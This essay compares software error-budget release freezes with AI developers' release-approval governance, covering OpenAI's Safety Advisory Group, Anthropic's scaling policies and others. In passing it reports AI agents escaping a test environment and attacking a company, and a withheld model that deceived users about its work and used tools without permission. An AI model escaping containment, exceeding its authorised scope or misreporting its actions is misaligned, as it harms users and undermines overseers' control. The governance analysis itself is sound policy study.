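Bramley, who helped write the Play team's policy, expects most early appeals to come from people asking whether the policy really applies to their case. He told Conversations about Software Engineering that a company needs a single executive with the power to answer, and that the answer should normally come straight from the document: "Look, the policy says this. This is what's happening." This executive enforces the policy when it is clear but somebody dislikes the result, whereas the CTO in Thurgood's policy interprets it when it is unclear. One person could do both jobs, but a CTO used to weighing arguments may find it hard not to do so even when the policy is clear.

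Bramley thinks that people will eventually stop appealing because they know what the sponsor will say. This is plausible only if the sponsor almost never gives in. If a two-week delay costs a product manager $40,000 and an appeal costs $1,000 worth of her time, an appeal is worth making whenever its chance of success is above one in forty. A sponsor who grants one appeal in ten to seem reasonable will keep hearing them for years. Silver bullets could help, because the sponsor can feel comfortable refusing every appeal if product managers have another way to get the occasional launch through.

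Bramley also prefers one published policy for the whole company, so that everyone knows what to expect. With a single policy, a manager can't argue that her team agreed to milder rules. Services with different needs can still have different SLOs. A login system that many other services depend on might have a target of 99.999% and a minor web page 99.9%, but the same rules would apply once either had used up its budget.

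His advice on winning over the sponsor fits less well with strict enforcement. He suggests collecting three to six months of data before writing the policy, and using postmortems to show how much money and trust outages have lost. He thinks it fair that SREs make a business case for reliability, since product managers have to make one for every feature. But he also suggests comparing the cost of an outage with the value of a particular feature over the next couple of weeks, which reopens the case-by-case argument that the policy was supposed to end. The comparison is useful when the executives decide whether to sign the policy. If the sponsor repeats it at every freeze, product managers with good figures will keep appealing.

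### What the SREs can do if nobody listens

A signature mainly helps when the person who signed would be embarrassed to go back on it. If an executive has approved the policy, Bramley says, SREs can remind her that she promised to take it seriously. If no executive will sign, he doesn't think the policy is worth writing. Asked what a team should do if its product owner ignores the policy and the engineers are overwhelmed by weekend operations work, he said he didn't know, but advised engineers not to wear themselves out keeping a service alive for a company that doesn't care about it.

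An executive can also give the SREs a stricter response than the policy promises, which is the reverse of a silver bullet. In extreme cases, Google lets a team declare an emergency with high-level approval and set aside all requests from other teams. The emergency lasts until the service is back within its SLO and the team has made another miss less likely.

The reporting line matters because an SRE who blocks a launch annoys people with influence. Ben Treynor Sloss, the founder of SRE, said on Google's podcast that he runs networking, data centres and site reliability engineering for the whole company. His SRE organisation has 4,000 software engineers, according to Google's *Production Problems Are For All! with Ben Treynor Sloss*. A development director who wants a freeze lifted presumably can't order the SREs to lift it, since they answer to a different vice president. She has to persuade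 them or take the dispute to someone senior to both.

Many companies have no separate SRE team. Conflux's *SRE in practice*, an article on Google's methods, argues that error budgets can work without one. That seems right for dividing engineers' time, but it is less convincing for a freeze, because developers who run their own service would have to stop their own launches, and only their managers could force them to.

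An independent SRE team can also have too much control over SLOs. In Google's *The One With SLOs*, an episode of the same podcast, Brian Singer of the software vendor Nobl9 warns against central SRE teams that write the SLOs for everybody else. Teams tend not to use targets they did not choose. In the larger companies where he has seen SLOs work, the central team advises the others and sometimes arbitrates between them, but does not own their SLOs.

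As a last resort, the SREs can hand the service back to its developers. In the Datadog talk's example, a service is allowed to fail 0.1% of the time but has outgrown its database and fails 0.2%. There is no bad release to revert, and a freeze would not add database capacity. The SREs want the developers to move to a different database and ask for that work to be added to the quarterly objectives. Meanwhile, they may buy larger machines, or lower the target so that alerts stop waking people for a fault that nobody can fix that night. If the two sides still can't agree on how urgent the work is, the SREs may leave and support a service whose developers will cooperate.

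The threat to withdraw SREs is unpleasant because developers would then have to deal with the alerts themselves. It is also believable because Google does not have enough SREs for every service. In IT Revolution's *Google SRE Interview* (2023), two of Google's SRE leaders call this scarcity deliberate. Withdrawal is not always a punishment, since Google also suggests that SREs step back from services that run so well they hardly need SREs.

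When SREs hand a service back to its developers, its users don't benefit in the short term. The database is still too small, releases continue, and the SREs who objected no longer work on it. The service may improve if the developers learn from being woken at night, but if they put up with it, the SREs have used their last means of pressure and lost their influence over the next launch. SREs don't have this option in a company where developers already run everything they build.

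### Slow burns

Bramley expects the SREs to call on the sponsor most often over small overruns, such as a failure rate of 0.11% against a limit of 0.1%. Part of the difficulty is statistical. If the mobile game's errors were independent of one another, the count would vary by chance by roughly the square root of the expected number:

| Period | Errors expected at 0.1% | Errors expected at 0.11% | Typical chance variation |
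| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 day | 36 | 39 | 6 |
| 1 week | 250 | 275 | 16 |
| 4 weeks | 1,000 | 1,100 | 32 |

After a day, nobody can tell the two rates apart. After four weeks, the excess is about three times the variation expected by chance, so the developers can no longer reasonably blame bad luck. Real errors come in bunches, so the count varies more than this. The Google engineers in the Datadog talk therefore want several days of data before anyone treats a slow burn as a real problem.

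The developers' other argument does not weaken with time. The extra errors come to 100 in a million requests, and very few players will notice them. Yet under Thurgood's policy they have worse consequences than a single outage. The freeze after an outage ends by itself, but a steady error rate of 0.11% keeps the total at about 1,100 for as long as the fault lasts, so the freeze has no end date until somebody finds the cause.

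A silver bullet is not much use here, because it lets one launch through while the slow burn blocks them all. The company has to put engineers on the fault or decide that 99.9% was too strict. Bramley would look for complaints on social media, in forums and in support calls. If there were none, he would question whether the SLO had detected a real problem. Product managers with a blocked launch will probably want to lower the target whether or not there are complaints, which is a good reason to gather that evidence before the budget runs out.

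### Calling a launch something else

Developers who can't get an exception may relabel their launch. The founder of SRE, in the account that O'Reilly published, describes this at companies with conventional launch reviews, where developers call their launches flag flips, incremental updates or "cherrypicks" (selected changes copied into a version already in use). They also split a product into parts so that fewer features need a launch review. He presents Google's approach as the alternative, so his account is not evidence that developers evade freezes.

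An error budget reduces developers' incentive to mislabel changes. A launch review catches only what developers call a launch, whereas monitoring counts errors whatever the change that caused them was called. Developers gain nothing from relabeling a change while budget remains, but during a freeze the label can determine whether the change is released. Under Thurgood's policy, they would have to misuse one of the two exemptions. The Play team stops only feature releases, so someone has to decide whether an "incremental update" contains a feature, much as an AI developer has to decide whether a model update is big enough to review. This narrower freeze lets more useful work continue, but it requires someone to judge the labels honestly.

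### How many companies enforce a policy

The evidence on enforcement is mostly anecdotal. McCoy and Forsgren's April 2020 report draws on a survey of 572 people in the industry, which included no questions about error budgets. Only 46% of respondents used SLOs, and a company needs an SLO before it can have an error budget, so at most 46% could have had a policy. The real share was probably well below that, and 12% of those with SLOs set their strictest target at 100%, which leaves no budget to manage.

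The survey question closest to this subject was what happens after a service misses its SLO. Among respondents who had SLOs and answered, 90% reported some action, and 73% chose internal action without discipline, which could equally mean a freeze or a meeting. When asked what leads them to review their SLOs, only 12% mentioned an overspent error budget, while a quarter said they do so when management demands it.

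The sample also makes the figures hard to apply to companies in general. It consisted of people interested in software development and operations, a third of them in the technology industry, and such people are probably more likely than most to use SLOs. But about four in ten of the SLO users had started within the past year, so some may have added a policy since.

The other accounts come from people who work with these policies or sell tools for them. In 2019, Rensin asked a conference audience he could expect to know the subject who had written an error budget or a policy and then had to live under it. He saw what he would "generously call" a minority of hands. Majors and Ewerlöf (2025), in *Reliability Engineering Mindset*, discuss the gap between Google's ideals and practice elsewhere. They see SLOs as a way for a team to push back against micromanagement, which a team can do without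 ever stopping a release.

Alex Hidalgo, a former Google SRE who now works with Singer at Nobl9, is more critical in The One With SLOs. He thinks Google's first two SRE books were wrong to dwell on the rule that teams ship features while they have budget left and work on reliability when they don't. The rule suited most teams at Google, but some teams elsewhere don't own the code they run, so they have no releases to stop. Singer says it is shockingly common for a team to be responsible for an SLO without any authority over the service. He also says some companies hear about the rule, decide they could never follow it, and give up on SLOs. Nobl9 sells software for managing SLOs, so both men have a commercial reason to favour looser uses that more customers could adopt.

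## Who approves or withholds a model at AI developers

A safety team at an AI developer makes its case in writing. The value of an advisory group's recommendation then depends on whether the executive who decides can reject it and on who chose the group's members.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025) sets out the steps from report to decision for the most dangerous capabilities. It covers "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is a system's ability to speed up AI research.

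OpenAI sets two capability thresholds for each category of risk it tracks. A model with High capability significantly increases an existing risk, while a model with Critical capability creates a new kind of threat. In cybersecurity, for example, a model reaches High if it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs them during development.

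### Which models OpenAI reviews

Version 2 applies to a release if the model has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold and no earlier report on safeguards covers the risk. That includes every frontier model OpenAI plans to release publicly, and any agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) that substantially advances the frontier, even if only OpenAI's staff will use it. It also includes major changes to an existing model, such as letting customers train it further or publishing its weights.

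Smaller updates need a review only if they bring an "unexpectedly significant" increase in capability. This is slightly circular, because OpenAI may not discover such an increase unless it runs the tests. When it is unclear whether a model needs a review, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group of leaders from different parts of the company, makes the final decision. In most other matters the SAG can only recommend, but here it has something like the power to exempt a release.

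A developer has the same reason to call a model minor as a software team has to call a launch a flag flip. The day before OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying the model was "not a frontier model". Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, which reported this in April 2025, does not name who made that judgement.

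### From the test results to the SAG

Suppose OpenAI wants to release a new model that is unusually good at hacking. Before the release, testers run automated evaluations on a version that almost never refuses a request, because a determined attacker would also try to get round refusals. They also give it the best available tools. OpenAI decides in advance which score indicates that the model may have reached a threshold, which makes it harder to pick a convenient pass mark later. It treats the results as a lower bound on what the model can do, since attackers may find better techniques after the release.

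The results go into a Capabilities Report for the SAG. The SAG can decide that the model has crossed the threshold and recommend safeguards. If the scores were below the chosen level, it can decide that the model hasn't crossed the threshold and recommend no further action. Or it can ask for a "deep dive", such as attacks by human experts or tests by an outside organisation.

The SAG also considers how good the tests were and any other evidence, so a high score alone doesn't determine whether a model has crossed the threshold. Thurgood's freeze starts automatically, but at OpenAI people have to agree that the threshold has been crossed. They may have good reasons to doubt a high score, but they may also be under pressure to find reasons to doubt it.

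OpenAI seems to have been cautious about this in at least some cases. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which explains how the company meets Californian and European law, reports that OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were over it. This is past practice, and a future SAG could interpret uncertain results differently.

If the hacking model is rated High, the SAG also needs a Safeguards Report. The report lists the ways the model could lead to severe harm and the safeguard against each. It also covers how well the safeguards work, how much risk remains, and any weaknesses in the evidence. OpenAI considers harm from people misusing a model separately from harm a model causes by itself.

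For misuse, the report can argue that the model will refuse dangerous requests, that monitors will catch attackers in time, or that only trustworthy people will have access. Suppose 1,000 attackers try to use the hacking model. It refuses 95% of them, and the monitors stop 90% of the rest before they do serious damage:

attackers who succeed = 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 5

The estimate of 5 assumes that the two safeguards fail independently. If a trick that gets past the model also gets past the monitors, the number could be as high as 50. If access were restricted so that only one attacker in ten could get an account, the expected number would fall from 5 to 0.5, or from 50 to 5.

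Five failures in 1,000 might be tolerable for an ordinary website, but the SAG has to consider what those five attackers could do. It also considers which comparable models are already available from other companies.

### The SAG's three findings

After reading both reports, the SAG can reach one of three findings about the safeguards:

| Finding | Recommendation | Possible result for the hacking model |
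| --- | --- | --- |
| The SAG is confident that the safeguards reduce the risk enough | Release the model | All customers get access, with refusals and monitoring |
| The SAG needs more evidence | Test the safeguards further | Outside experts try to get past the monitors |
| The safeguards do not reduce the risk enough | Change the conditions of release or strengthen the safeguards | Only verified security companies get access |

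None of these is a recommendation never to release the model. Even when the safeguards are inadequate, the SAG looks for conditions that would make a release acceptable, and OpenAI wants its recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". This resembles the Play team's policy, under which SREs redirect traffic or repair a fault before they consider stopping releases. OpenAI's approach probably makes the SAG's advice easier to accept, but it also means that a SAG member who thinks a model is too dangerous to release has to express this as a demand for safeguards that nobody can yet build.

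Version 2 sets no deadline for the SAG and no minimum period for testing, so a product team with a fixed launch date can shorten the tests. The SAG's main way to resist this is to find that it needs more evidence. In April 2025, according to Obsolete, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company's practices were still "really rigorous" and that such descriptions were not very fair.

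### What the chief executive can do

All the SAG's recommendations go to "OpenAI Leadership", which Appendix B of OpenAI's framework defines as the chief executive or their designee. That person decides whether to release the model and may accept any risk that remains after the safeguards.

The decision-maker can therefore reject the SAG's advice. Appendix B goes further and allows leadership to decide without the SAG's participation, since the SAG does not have the ability to "filibuster". This is sensible because a committee that could block a decision by never finishing its review would have an unintended veto. But the clause is broader than that reason requires, because it lets leadership go ahead on the first day. OpenAI could have given the SAG two weeks and let leadership proceed if it missed the deadline.

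Leadership also appoints the SAG's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes any final decisions the SAG needs. If the members disagree about the hacking model, the chair can decide alone and send the result to the executive who appointed her and decides on reappointments. The members are less independent than Google's SREs, who report to a different vice president from the developers whose launches they block. Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at OpenAI for five years, chaired the SAG in April 2025, according to Obsolete. OpenAI did not name the other members, and it expects the chair to rotate.

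OpenAI's two frameworks describe different limits on this power. Under version 2, a High model "must have" adequate safeguards before its release, yet leadership can accept the remaining risk after the SAG has found them inadequate. An executive who did so could argue that the SAG was wrong about the safeguards, or that the risk was worth taking. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI does not release a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels, which seems to rule out the second argument. OpenAI must also write down why the risk is acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that judgement. But the newer framework refers back to Appendix B for the details of who decides, so the same executive judges what is acceptable.

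The two documents also set different thresholds for harm. The Frontier Governance Framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. A model that could help someone cause 500 deaths could therefore fall under the newer framework but not reach the level of severe harm that version 2 is meant to prevent.

OpenAI doesn't limit how often leadership may reject the SAG's advice. Somebody with a silver bullet at a software company has to consider whether a later launch will need it more, but an OpenAI executive can reject the advice now and still reject it later. The prospect of having to explain the decision may restrain the executive. OpenAI promises to document the SAG's decisions and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of its recommendation, subject to limits for very sensitive information. The Safety and Security Committee can review the executive's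 decision, and the board can reverse it.

For major releases, OpenAI also promises to publish its reasons for going ahead, but it doesn't have to include the SAG's recommendation. It could explain why it released the hacking model without revealing that the SAG had advised against it, so outsiders can't tell how often OpenAI releases a model against the SAG's advice.

### Urgent cases

Appendix B has a "fast track" for rare cases where a risk of severe harm develops quickly, such as when OpenAI learns that a model is less safe than it thought. OpenAI can ask the SAG to process a report urgently, and the SAG's chair should coordinate with leadership on any immediate reaction.

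The clause speeds up the normal process without giving anyone new authority. If the hacking model is already in use and somebody publishes a method that defeats both its refusals and its monitors, the chair still has to reach the chief executive or a designated deputy. Version 2 doesn't specify how quickly this must happen, or who may withdraw the model if neither answers. Google lets the engineer in charge of a rollout reverse it first and explain later. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework mentions a separate incident response plan, with teams that can act to contain an incident. The plan may well give those teams powers that Appendix B does not, but the framework only outlines it.

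### Who prepares the evidence

Version 2 does not specify who writes the reports that the SAG reads. OpenAI's earlier *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* gave the technical work to a Preparedness team. In August 2026 a dispute began over whether OpenAI still had that team.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Constantin's summary of the report in *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. OpenAI reportedly described the change as streamlining ahead of selling shares to the public, and apparently nobody lost a job.

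An OpenAI spokesperson denied it to The Next Web, which had published Constantin's article: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said that OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical capabilities, and for AI self-improvement, who all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Next Web added the reply to the article and admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publication. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report at that point.

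Both sides describe specialists with separate areas of responsibility, but they disagree about whether the result is still a Preparedness team. The arrangement was not entirely new, since the organisation that the Financial Times described in 2026 looks quite like the one that OpenAI described in 2025. OpenAI had moved Aleksander Mądry, the first head of the team whom Obsolete mentions, to other work in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had left the role by April 2025, when a spokesperson said that several teams shared the preparedness work. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a new head of preparedness, who would develop threat models and run capability evaluations (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

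Still, the division of work could affect what the SAG sees. Constantin's main criticism is that no single team has the whole picture any more. For example, the cyber specialists might find that a model can break into company networks, while another group finds that it can work for days without instructions. Either result might look manageable by itself, but together they mean that the model could carry out an attack nobody asked for. In that case, version 2 calls for a report on safeguards against misalignment, the risk that the model pursues aims its developer did not intend. If OpenAI's account is right, noticing such combinations is presumably Jain's job, so a great deal depends on one person.

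David Robinson, who wrote the published safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he quit, has also criticised the speed of the process, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, he argued that OpenAI's sprint from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. He did not think more rules would be enough, and wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with backup systems that catch human mistakes. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Robinson's view deserves some weight because he saw the launches from the inside, but his criticism of the pace and culture is not evidence that leadership overruled the SAG on any of the 12.

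### The rewrite that OpenAI announced in August 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. The company said the framework, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI had concluded that its next model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It also admitted that it had not been monitoring the model that escaped in July, because it had underestimated what that model could do.

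OpenAI chooses safeguards according to how capable it thinks a model is. If the first estimate is too low, everyone later in the process may follow the procedure correctly and still approve safeguards that are too weak.

OpenAI does not seem to have published the new version of its Preparedness Framework by mid-November 2026, so version 2 appears to be the latest published version. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists nine announcements from 7 October to 9 November. They include a new edition of the Model Spec, which describes how models should behave, but no Preparedness Framework. The recent entries on OpenAI's *Safety Systems* page, which go back to the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September, don't include one either.

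The delay matters because OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it had no model with Critical capability and expected to update the framework before it had one. Astra is now on the market, and OpenAI refers to Astra's "critical cybersecurity capabilities". Version 2 gives detailed examples of safeguards for High models, but for Critical models it requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified the safeguards. OpenAI may have specified them privately or in another document, but the published framework doesn't state what standard the SAG was supposed to apply to Astra.

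### Safety cases and stage reviews

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for "safety cases", which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that these first guidelines apply to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, and not to internal or external deployment. Under the guidelines, the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist approve a training run, according to thezvi's AI news commentary *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The guidelines also let people record dissents before the run starts.

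If all three have to agree, each has a veto. This would make a training run harder to approve than a release under version 2, where one executive can overrule everybody else below the board. thezvi would like more people to have a veto, including the board and some of the technical staff, because three senior managers may share the same blind spots. But more vetoes would also make it easier to stop a harmless project, and they might add less safety than they seem to, because each person could assume that the others had checked carefully.

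On 18 November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) extended the idea of reviews to a model's whole life. OpenAI divides it into three stages:

| Stage | What happens | Main protection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research | OpenAI trains and tests the model in closed environments | Isolation from the internet, and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees use the model for practical work | Greater reliance on the model's own alignment and on system-level controls |
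| External deployment | People and organisations outside OpenAI get access | The same, with wider access |

A model needs a safety review before it can move to the next stage. If nobody completes the review, the model stays at its current stage, so the default is much like a freeze. Under version 2, by contrast, the main decision usually came just before public release, though large internal uses of a High cyber model also required safeguards.

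The step from research to internal deployment may be the riskier one. Once a model is deployed internally, employees can let it use the wider internet, Slack, and the company's code and infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the post. A model that behaves badly there could leak confidential data or get round security restrictions months before any customer sees it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* quotes OpenAI acknowledging in August that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

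OpenAI is vague about the SAG's role. OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG, and the Safety and Security Committee may oversee them. Under version 2, the SAG must review every covered release, so the looser wording possibly refers to the many smaller decisions in the earlier stages. It could also mean that some stage reviews go no further than the people who built the model. If so, a model might reach thousands of employees before anyone on the SAG had looked at it.

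### GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, less than a month after launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI cancelled the planned release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Researchers had raised concerns during internal tests. The best public account is Jain's interview with the Wall Street Journal, which thezvi quotes at length.

Jain said that the new model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two respects. It was more deceptive, and was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It also did badly on what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". It would continue with a task without asking the user for permission, and sometimes used external tools and services even when this might be unsafe. For example, a model with both faults, if asked to tidy up a folder, might delete files it had no permission to touch and then report that it had only moved them.

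In the accounts published so far, OpenAI has not named who made the decision or who advised on it. Under Appendix B, the decision belonged to Sam Altman, the chief executive, or someone he had designated. Altman defended it on television as part of the normal course of business, saying the model would not have been good for users. Jain was probably close to the decision, since she explained the test results and the research leaders report to her, but that doesn't establish that she made it.

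OpenAI has apparently not disclosed the scores, or how much worse than GPT-6 Astra a model has to be before OpenAI withholds it. It is also not known whether the SAG made a recommendation or, if it did, which of its three findings it reached. The concerns about deception would fit a finding that the safeguards were inadequate, because OpenAI accepts "value alignment" as a safeguard only if a model has shown very few signs of deception or scheming. Altman's explanation suggests instead that executives turned down a disappointing product and that the Preparedness Framework hardly mattered.

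If the model was withheld because the SAG found its safeguards inadequate, a future chief executive who wanted to release a similar one would have to reject a documented recommendation, but if it was withheld as a product decision, the executive could just decide differently. If the next model deceived users as often but wrote much better code, a rule about deception would still prevent its release, while a judgement about what is good for users might not.

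Using the previous model as the standard also has a weakness. If a new model must be no more deceptive than the last, then whatever deception GPT-6 Astra shows becomes acceptable in the next model, because OpenAI has already released Astra. An SLO, by contrast, is a fixed limit, so a service can improve and still miss it. OpenAI may have a fixed limit as well, but Jain's remarks mention only the comparison.

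The decision does show that OpenAI will withhold a finished model for safety reasons, at some commercial cost. thezvi thought it left Anthropic in a strong position with its newest model, Claude Opus 5.5. But no disagreement between OpenAI's executives and its safety staff has become public, so the case is weak evidence of what would happen if Jain or the SAG wanted to withhold a model and Altman wanted to release it.

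It is also uncertain how long the decision will last. The Journal reported that OpenAI was "scrapping" the release but hoped to train the same base model further and use it for later versions of GPT-6. By November OpenAI described GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of "holding back" models when it needs more time to meet its standards. OpenAI has gone ahead with other GPT-6.1 models. It published a safety document for GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October and lists GPT-6.1 Sol among its latest models. It is unclear how these relate to the withheld model, so the name "GPT-6.1" on OpenAI's website doesn't show that the company has reversed its decision.

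### Other developers

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in May 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the company could release a model. Employees first wrote a report on the model's capabilities and, if necessary, another on its safeguards, and internal teams that knew the work commented on them. The officer's duties included approving decisions on training and release, so on paper Anthropic's chief executive, unlike OpenAI's, could not decide alone.

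The officer was not an outsider, however. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, so he helped to lead the research whose results he had to judge. Anthropic replaced version 2.2 in February 2026, and the division of powers in the older version may not match the one in force now:

| Power | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) |
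| --- | --- | --- |
| Withhold a model | The chief executive or a designated person, after advice from the SAG | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Exempt a model from full review | The SAG, in unclear cases | Models without a large enough advance were exempt, but the officer could still require a review |
| Release despite adverse advice | The chief executive or a designated person, even without the SAG | The chief executive and the officer, since internal reviewers only commented |
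| Revert a model in use | No named person; the SAG's chair coordinates with leadership in urgent cases | The company had to replace a model it could not make safe; no separate person named |

Other companies' 2025 frameworks were less specific about which individuals decide. Microsoft's February 2025 framework gave the final decision to the executive officers responsible for its AI governance programme, or their delegates, after they had received the test results and a recommendation. Google DeepMind's framework from the same month allowed general release only after an "appropriate corporate governance body" had accepted the safety case. It gave three internal councils as examples, including the AGI Safety Council, but did not assign the decision to any of them.

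Under Meta's framework of February 2025, a leadership team could approve a model, ask for more tests or require further safeguards, but the framework did not list the team's members. In its framework of August 2025, xAI promised to appoint "risk owners" for particular risks but named nobody to approve a release, so an engineer who wanted to object to a launch could not have learned from the framework whom to ask.

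## Exceptions, rule changes and skipped reviews at AI developers

An AI developer can release a model that its safety framework seems to forbid without anyone overruling the safety staff. The framework may contain an exception, the company may amend the framework, or someone may decide that it doesn't apply to the model. Software teams can do similar things during a release freeze by stretching the definition of a P0 issue, loosening the SLO or classifying a launch as a flag flip.

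### When a competitor goes first

Suppose a competitor releases a model that is as good at hacking as OpenAI's and does little to prevent misuse. Under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework (April 2025), OpenAI could then lower the safeguards it requires for its own model. It would first have to "rigorously confirm" what the competitor had done. It would also have to judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and stay more protective than the competitor, with information to back up that claim.

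Fortune (2025) described the clause as permission for OpenAI to release a model with "critical risk" once a rival had released a similar one, whereas OpenAI had previously ruled out anything above "medium risk". The clause is narrower than Fortune's summary suggests, because it lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards but not abandon them. Safety experts disagreed about the new framework.

The case for the clause is that attackers who already have an unprotected model gain little from a second one. Suppose the competitor's model leads to 100 successful attacks a year and OpenAI's model leads to two. If lighter safeguards raise OpenAI's figure to ten, the total goes from 102 to 110, an increase of about 8%. Some of the eight extra attacks would have happened anyway with the competitor's model, so the true increase may be smaller.

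This becomes a problem when several companies make the same calculation. If five careful companies each go from two attacks to ten, the total rises from 110 to 150, or 36%, though each company adds only about 7%. OpenAI doesn't define a "meaningful" increase, and it makes the assessment itself.

Staying more protective than the competitor is a weak limit when the competitor is careless. If the competitor stops half of all attacks, OpenAI could go from stopping 95% to stopping 60% and still meet that limit. Out of 1,000 attacks, 400 would then succeed instead of 50. The requirement to confirm the facts may restrain OpenAI more, since a company rarely knows exactly how a rival monitors its users.

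OpenAI can also take competitors into account without using the clause. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) already weighs other companies' models in ordinary reviews, so it could accept weaker safeguards in such a review without OpenAI having to announce that it had adjusted its requirements.

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve it. Anthropic may argue that its models add little to a danger that other companies' models create anyway. If that argument plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of the directors, must also approve the report.

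| Condition | OpenAI, version 2 | Anthropic, version 3.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence about competitors | Rigorous confirmation | An account of how their models and safeguards compare |
| Level of safeguards | Higher than the competitor's | No fixed relation to the competitor's |
| Publication | OpenAI acknowledges the adjustment | The Risk Report explains the argument, possibly with redactions |
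| Approval | No special procedure | The board and the Trust, if the argument plays a major role |

Anthropic must also describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. But the policy doesn't define a "major role", and the officer decides how to interpret it. An officer who thought the argument had played only a minor role could keep the decision at the executive level.

Two other companies allowed for competitors in less visible ways. Google DeepMind warned in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the rules might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta published a framework the same month that defined its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. A competitor's release could therefore put a Meta model below the threshold without Meta needing an exception.

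### Anthropic's pause commitment

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a rule much like a freeze. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the company's system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models became too capable for its safeguards. GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, says in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the rule also covered releases.

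The commitment already had an exception in version 2.2, where a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection. If Anthropic lowered them, it would have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 24 February, removed the commitment. Anthropic's main reason is that the risk to society depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stops and the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. In a statement to Business Insider, the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Semafor's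 *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

Anthropic replaced the commitment with Risk Reports and with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it explicitly does not treat as hard commitments. It also kept a duty to delay in some circumstances. This duty applies only to a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or dramatically accelerate AI progress:

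| Situation | What version 3.4 requires |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
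| At least one competitor has such a model and weak safeguards | No delay, though Anthropic "would strongly consider" a pause |
| Anthropic can't tell how close or how careful its competitors are | Its best judgement |

The duty to delay is therefore weakest in a close race against a careless competitor, where the danger may well be greatest. Anthropic would reply that a pause does the least good in that situation. That is a stronger argument for continuing to train models than for releasing them. If Anthropic trains a model and uses it only for safety research, it keeps much of the benefit without releasing another dangerous system to the public.

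The critics object more to the broken promise than to the reasoning. TheZvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such commitments by AI companies worthless. The essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, on the forum LessWrong, concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A critic replied that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the company had bound itself this way, and had said he should hold it to that commitment.

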